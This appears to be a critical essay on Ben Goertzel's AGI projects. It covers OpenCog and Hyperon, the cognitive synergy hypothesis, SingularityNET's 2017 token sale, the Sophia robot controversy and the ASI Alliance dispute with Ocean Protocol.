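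About 18 months after downloading OpenCog in November 2009, another critic, a programmer, complained that essential pieces were missing because they still belonged to Novamente, and that an outsider could do nothing with the rest. Jared Wigmore, one of the project's leaders, called the accusation spurious. He said that the team had released all the major features during 2008 and 2009 and that the instructions for compiling the code were public. Some Novamente features were missing, he said, because programmers had written them hastily for commercial contracts and it was easier to rewrite them. The critic then accepted that the code might have improved since he tried it. Wigmore's reply answers the charge that Goertzel was withholding the software, but it also confirms that OpenCog did not yet contain everything that Novamente had.

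The argument about theory was harder to settle. One critic accused Goertzel of magical thinking because he explained the self as the "emergent" behaviour of many cooperating pattern-recognising agents. Someone else replied that "emergent" is a perfectly good word for behaviour that follows from known parts in a way nobody can yet calculate. That is true, but an engineer also needs a reason to expect these parts to produce intelligence rather than a large, slow program. Wigmore said the project's publications combined intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, and accepted that these did not amount to a proof.

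### Why half a system might show so little

Goertzel's main defence is cognitive synergy, his hypothesis that different AI methods sharing one memory can help each other past obstacles that none could overcome alone. If he is right, a system with half its components might show far less than half its final ability, because most of that ability comes from the components working together. He made an earlier version of this argument in the Webmind essay, where he imagined investors abandoning a team of rocket engineers who had only the nosecone left to fit. When the investors object that the rocket doesn't fly, the engineers reply, "No, of course it doesn't fly. It isn't finished yet."

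Some machines, such as rockets, show little of what they can do until they are complete. But a half-built system would also show little if its design did not work. Weak results are therefore no evidence for synergy, though they count against it less than they would against a design whose abilities should grow steadily.

A small team could still test some of the hypothesis's predictions. In 2001 Goertzel wrote that one group of Webmind's agents found loose associations that guided its reasoning, while an evolutionary process formed new concepts for the reasoning agents to evaluate. Each of these claims involves only two methods. If PLN alone solved 20 out of 100 problems and MOSES alone solved 15, the two run separately could solve at most 35 between them. If a joined system solved 50 with the same total computing time, at least 15 of those would be problems that neither method could solve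 alone. Adding attention allocation should then produce a further jump. If the joined system never did better than the separate ones, the case for finishing the other components would be much weaker.

*ActPC-Geom* (2025), a theoretical paper connected with Hyperon, cites what appears to be the closest published attempt, a paper that Goertzel, Misgana Bayetta Belachew and two colleagues presented at the 2016 AGI conference. They paired logical inference with attention allocation to control combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible steps in an argument soon becomes too large to search. This is the right sort of pairing to study, but a good result for two components would not settle the larger claim about the whole design.

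Researchers outside Goertzel's projects have tried something similar. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program without neural networks that solves visual puzzles by searching for short rules. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either system alone.

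This supports Goertzel's general view that symbolic and neural methods belong together. It is weaker support for synergy, which requires one method to help the other when it gets stuck partway through a problem. A combination of this kind can outperform either system alone simply because the two solve different puzzles.

Goertzel also blames a shortage of money, with good reason. Webmind ran out of funds while its engineers were still trying to make the AI Engine fast enough to teach. In about 2011, apart from the Hong Kong team and some students in China, OpenCog's contributors were mostly working through commercial contracts that did not always advance the project. They could not be expected to finish such a large design under those conditions. But AlexNot needs only 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, and two people built it with some help from Claude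 models. Lack of money therefore explains why there is no complete system much better than it explains why there is no convincing small test.

### Hyperon and the competition

By about 2020, OpenCog's developers had concluded that they needed to rebuild it almost from scratch. Two of them, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than Torch, especially when Torch ran on graphics chips.

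The rewrite, Hyperon, keeps Atomspace and adds the programming language MeTTa. Most software keeps programs and data separate, but a MeTTa program sits in Atomspace alongside the facts it works on, so the system can examine and rewrite its own programs. In a simple example from the 2023 paper, the programmer stores the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A query then searches for facts that match the pattern "$x is a robot", where $x is the unknown part. It finds Sophia and inserts the name into a new expression, "I know Sophia the robot". MeTTa can do the same with far more complicated patterns, including patterns inside other programs.

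Goertzel had once considered inventing a programming language "a temptation that the serious AGI researcher should probably resist", because people who gave in to it often spent their careers on the language and never got to AGI. He now argues that his team has learned from its earlier prototypes what the language must do. Potapov gives a more specific reason, which is that if the developers wrote the reasoning rules in Python, Hyperon could run them but could not reason about them. Being able to reason about its own rules is an advantage for a system that is supposed to improve itself, but the team must also make a new language run fast.

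MORK is a new engine designed to run MeTTa quickly. According to its project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, it has "the potential to accelerate important use cases by thousands to millions of times". This is a claim about potential rather than a measured result, which would include the task, the machine, and the running times before and after. In 2001, Goertzel also expected a very large speed-up for Webmind. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reported that late in 2025 he released a white paper joining Hyperon to PRIMUS, a set of processes for managing goals and discovering patterns.

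Hyperon has supporters outside the project. In March 2025, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* argued that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns, and expected Hyperon and two other designs "to shine" as precision and energy efficiency became more important. The claim about diminishing returns has held up poorly. Besides the maths and puzzle scores GPT-6 Astra achieved in September 2026, AGI Society lists it at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and at 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems. The argument about efficiency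 has held up better. Case and Danger estimate that AlexNot roughly matched the top three scores from the 2025 contest at less than one five-thousandth of the cost.

A direct comparison of Hyperon and Astra would mostly reflect OpenAI's budget. Since Goertzel wants to use language models as components, a fairer experiment would test the same model on the same problems with and without Hyperon, using equal computing time. If the model solved substantially more problems with Hyperon, that would be good evidence for his design.

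## Did cryptocurrency money and publicity help or harm the work?

Goertzel has often blamed slow progress on a shortage of money. In December 2017 his new organisation, SingularityNET, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling a cryptocurrency token. The sale gave him a chance to show what his designs could do with better funding. It also gave his organisations a financial interest in public excitement about AGI, and they promoted the sale with a robot that many people wrongly believed could think.

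### The marketplace and its token

On SingularityNET's marketplace, a developer might list a program that translates text, which customers can pay to use. The payment goes first to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases the money once the service delivers. Each developer sets a price per use and runs the AI on their own servers, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, so the blockchain handles only the listing and the payment.

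The services can also work together. *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of software that looks for swear words in the news and needs a translation service for articles in foreign languages. Goertzel had grander hopes for the network, and in a statement carried by Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever?* he called it an "emerging AGI global brain".

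Customers pay in the marketplace's own token, originally named AGI and later AGIX. Holders can also vote on some decisions or "stake" their tokens, locking them up in return for rewards. SingularityNET put 500 million tokens on sale, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017), and aimed to raise $36 million. Nearly 10,000 people registered, and VentureBeat reported more than $150 million in pledges before the sale opened. In a press release that FinSMEs (2017) published, SingularityNET put the final demand at $361 million and said it had capped individual purchases. The sale lasted 66 seconds, according to finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record*.

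In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and "legalese" had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". It is unclear how much of the money paid for OpenCog or Hyperon. SingularityNET's marketplace accepts any kind of AI, so it can work without OpenCog, although VentureBeat described SingularityNET as built on it. About a year after the token sale, Goertzel still acknowledged that OpenCog was short of money. He also expected the blockchain to help Hyperon indirectly. He and his colleagues proposed using it to find spare computing power on home computers and on server farms built for mining cryptocurrency.

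It is also hard to tell how many people use the marketplace. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) listed it as still in beta more than two years after the sale. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, called its adoption "gradual yet steadily expanding", but his profile doesn't give the number of customers or paid calls. His two main examples, a project on ageing called Rejuve and a computing network called NuNet, both began as SingularityNET spin-offs, so they are weak evidence of outside demand. More broadly, Mafrur argues that many AI-token projects copy ordinary AI services and add token payments and voting without offering anything new. SingularityNET does give small developers an open place to sell, but customers can already buy services such as translation elsewhere with a credit card.

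### Sophia the robot

Goertzel met the roboticist David Hanson in about 2007, he recalled in *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, from AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman. By 2017 he was running SingularityNET and was also chief scientist at Hanson's company, Hanson Robotics. Its best-known product was Sophia, a robot with a lifelike human face.

Goertzel told Quartz that Sophia ran different software for different occasions. In research, it could answer simple questions, such as whether a door was open. For speeches, staff gave it a text, and machine learning matched its expressions and pauses to the words. For conversations, it ran a chatbot that chose pre-written replies based on what the person had said and other information, including cryptocurrency prices. Goertzel compared this chatbot to Siri. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2017), a journalist asked Sophia how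 it learned things, and it responded by asking for opinions on "the Bitcoin bubble". Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not seem to know how it learned.

On *The Tonight Show* in 2017, however, Hanson agreed with the host that Sophia was "basically alive". That October, *A Robot's 'Father' Discusses Progress in AI* (2017), a United Nations article reprinted by Scoop, said that Sophia could respond to questions at the UN "using her artificial intelligence", but Quartz reported that people had supplied its lines there. Later that month, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. In November, the robot appeared at the Web Summit in Lisbon as SingularityNET's "Chief Humanoid" and, Vator reported, was the first to announce the token sale. Goertzel also spoke there. According to Yakowicz's *Meet Sophia*, he predicted that human-like robots would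 surpass human intelligence and help to end poverty, hunger and death.

In January 2018 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Facebook, attacked Business Insider for publishing an interview with Sophia. He wrote that Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic, called it "Potemkin AI" and "complete bullsh*t", and told the publication it was "complicit in this scam" (Ghosh, *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*). In a later post, quoted by The Daily Dot, he complained that Sophia's "puppeteers" were deceiving many people into thinking an animatronic puppet was intelligent.

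Goertzel replied to Ghosh that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He said that Facebook's AI was narrow too, and that it was "bullshit" for LeCun to treat one kind of narrow AI as real and the other as fake. He also put the criticism down to jealousy and attacked Facebook for spreading Russian propaganda, which had nothing to do with Sophia. His point about narrow AI was correct, but LeCun was mainly complaining that the presentation misled people. Sophia had been called "basically alive" on television, a claim nobody had made there about Facebook's photo-tagging software.

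Goertzel's statements about what Sophia could do were mostly accurate. Two months before LeCun's attack, he told Quartz that the robot "doesn't understand everything she's saying". He gave a similar account in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), but he also explained why the misunderstanding suited him. He called it "not ideal" that people took Sophia for AGI, but argued that believing AGI had arrived was a smaller error than believing it never would. He said a smiling robot face made people feel that AGI might be "nearby and viable", and he called the benefits of worldwide publicity for a startup "obvious". When The Verge asked about Hanson's exaggerations, Goertzel defended him as an artist speaking from the heart.

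So weeks before the token sale, Goertzel knew that people overestimated Sophia and saw benefits in the mistake. LeCun's word "scam" is too strong for someone who answered reporters' questions honestly, and there is no good evidence of how many buyers the robot influenced. But LeCun's complaint that the public was being misled was fair, and Goertzel could have done much more to correct that impression.

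### The ASI Alliance and the Ocean dispute

In March 2024 SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token, AGIX, with those of Fetch.ai, a platform for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, a data exchange. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), each platform required customers to pay in its own token, and a new token, ASI, would work across all three. Each AGIX would convert into 0.43335 ASI. The projects called themselves the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, with Goertzel as one of its four leaders. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* reported that the three tokens were worth a combined $7.6 billion at that month's prices, including all tokens yet to be issued.

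As a first step, holders of AGIX and OCEAN converted their tokens into Fetch.ai's token, FET. A December 2025 copy of the ASI Alliance website still listed the launch of the ASI token as "Date TBD", and FET was still trading under that name in November 2026.

Ocean left on 9 October 2025, saying that it needed independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in New York on 4 November. The dispute is over roughly 700 million OCEAN tokens set aside for community rewards. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs allege that Ocean moved these tokens to a Cayman Islands company, converted 661 million of them into about 286 million FET, and pushed down the price by selling roughly 263 million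 of the FET.

Ocean denies wrongdoing, and its lawyer called the case "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media. According to BeInCrypto, Ocean had already called accusations by Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, "false, misleading, and libelous", and said that the bodies holding the community tokens had never signed the merger agreement. In February 2026, Ocean's founders argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025).

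The two sides' figures are hard to reconcile. The lawsuit accuses the defendants of extracting more than $100 million, while ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* cites Ocean's statement that the Cayman company raised about $22.4 million. Selling 263 million FET for $22.4 million would mean an average price of 8.5 cents. But the yearly change given in InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap* implies that FET was worth about 27 cents in late November 2025, after Ocean had left. Either Ocean sold far fewer tokens than the plaintiffs allege, or the $22.4 million leaves out some of the proceeds.

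Goertzel is not a defendant, but he helped to lead the merger. He told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him and that he would leave the legal side to the lawyers. The Alliance relies on a joint paper from April 2024 that earmarked the tokens for community incentives. It says all three founding members accepted the paper. If Ocean is right about the merger agreement, the Alliance's leaders combined tokens worth billions of dollars without a signed commitment from whoever controlled one of the largest blocks.

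By 27 November 2026, FET had fallen to $0.1251, 96.4% below its peak. At the merger rate, one AGIX was then worth about 5.4 cents. If the $36 million raised in 2017 paid for all 500 million tokens, the original buyers paid an average of 7.2 cents, so those who never sold have lost money. Buyers who sold near the peak, when one AGIX converted into about $1.50 of FET, made large profits.

### Does he gain when people expect AGI soon?

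An organisation that holds tokens gains when their price rises, and news about AI can raise the price even if the organisation's own products haven't improved. Mafrur cites research showing that AI-related tokens had peak gains of more than 41% within two weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT. ChatGPT had not improved SingularityNET's services. Goertzel therefore has a conflict of interest when he tells the public that AGI is near.

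A conflict of interest does not show that Goertzel says things he doesn't believe. He was already giving early dates at Webmind in 2001, and he made his ten-year forecast 11 years before the token sale. Evidence of bad faith might include private doubts about his public dates, or forecasts that became bolder whenever he had tokens to sell. The closest example is from November 2017, when he told The Verge that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, without his usual condition about really trying. But in 2007 he had forecast that Novamente would need only five years to reach AGI if it had enough money, so one unconditional forecast is weak evidence of a change.

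AI companies that sell shares have the same incentive. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, for example, could benefit if investors believed their announcements that AGI had arrived. But shareholders own part of a company and its profits, while AGIX holders could spend, stake or vote with their tokens. A token's price probably depends more on excitement than a share's does, because there is little marketplace revenue to judge it by.

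Disclosing token holdings would help listeners judge such forecasts. When Goertzel and Ocean co-founder Trent McConaghy discussed the merger on The Jim Rutt Show, the host told listeners that he had long held both AGIX and OCEAN (*Transcript of EP 260*). Goertzel could make a similar disclosure whenever he gives a date for AGI.

Goertzel (2026) wrote about mixed motives himself in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a response to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow down. He argues that sincere worry and self-interest are often mixed, and that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives. He describes grandiosity and self-protection as things that happen to people, companies and nations under pressure, and adds that they have "happened to me more than once". He does not connect this general remark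 to tokens or to any forecast, but his theory implies that he could completely believe his own predictions and still be influenced by what he stands to gain.

Goertzel argues that tokens can keep AGI from depending on money from large companies or governments, which would then control it. The 2017 sale supports his argument about funding, since thousands of people signed up to pay for work that few investors had wanted to support. His argument about control is less convincing. AGIX holders could vote, but Mafrur notes that the SingularityNET Foundation led the strategy. Anyone rich enough could also buy more tokens. The Ocean lawsuit is partly about whether a small group moved community funds without asking the community.

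### Did the results improve once the money came?

The $36 million token sale helps test Goertzel's complaint that his own teams could not afford to show what their designs could do. A tenth of that money, if spent on research, would have paid for 24 years of a programmer's time at $150,000 a year. That should have been enough to find out whether two of OpenCog's methods solve more problems together than separately. The sale does not test his broader claim that AGI would have come sooner if the world had really tried, because $36 million was far too little for that, and the leading laboratories now spend vastly more.

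The work continued with Hyperon, which might not have happened without SingularityNET, but no one has yet convincingly shown that the combined design works. Perhaps most of the money went into the marketplace, as token buyers had reason to expect. In that case Hyperon may still have been short of funds, but Goertzel, as SingularityNET's chief executive, shares responsibility for that choice.

The publicity also had drawbacks. It took up much of the six months before the sale, and Goertzel admitted to The Verge that Sophia's presentation annoyed experts, the people he had spent a decade persuading to take AGI seriously.
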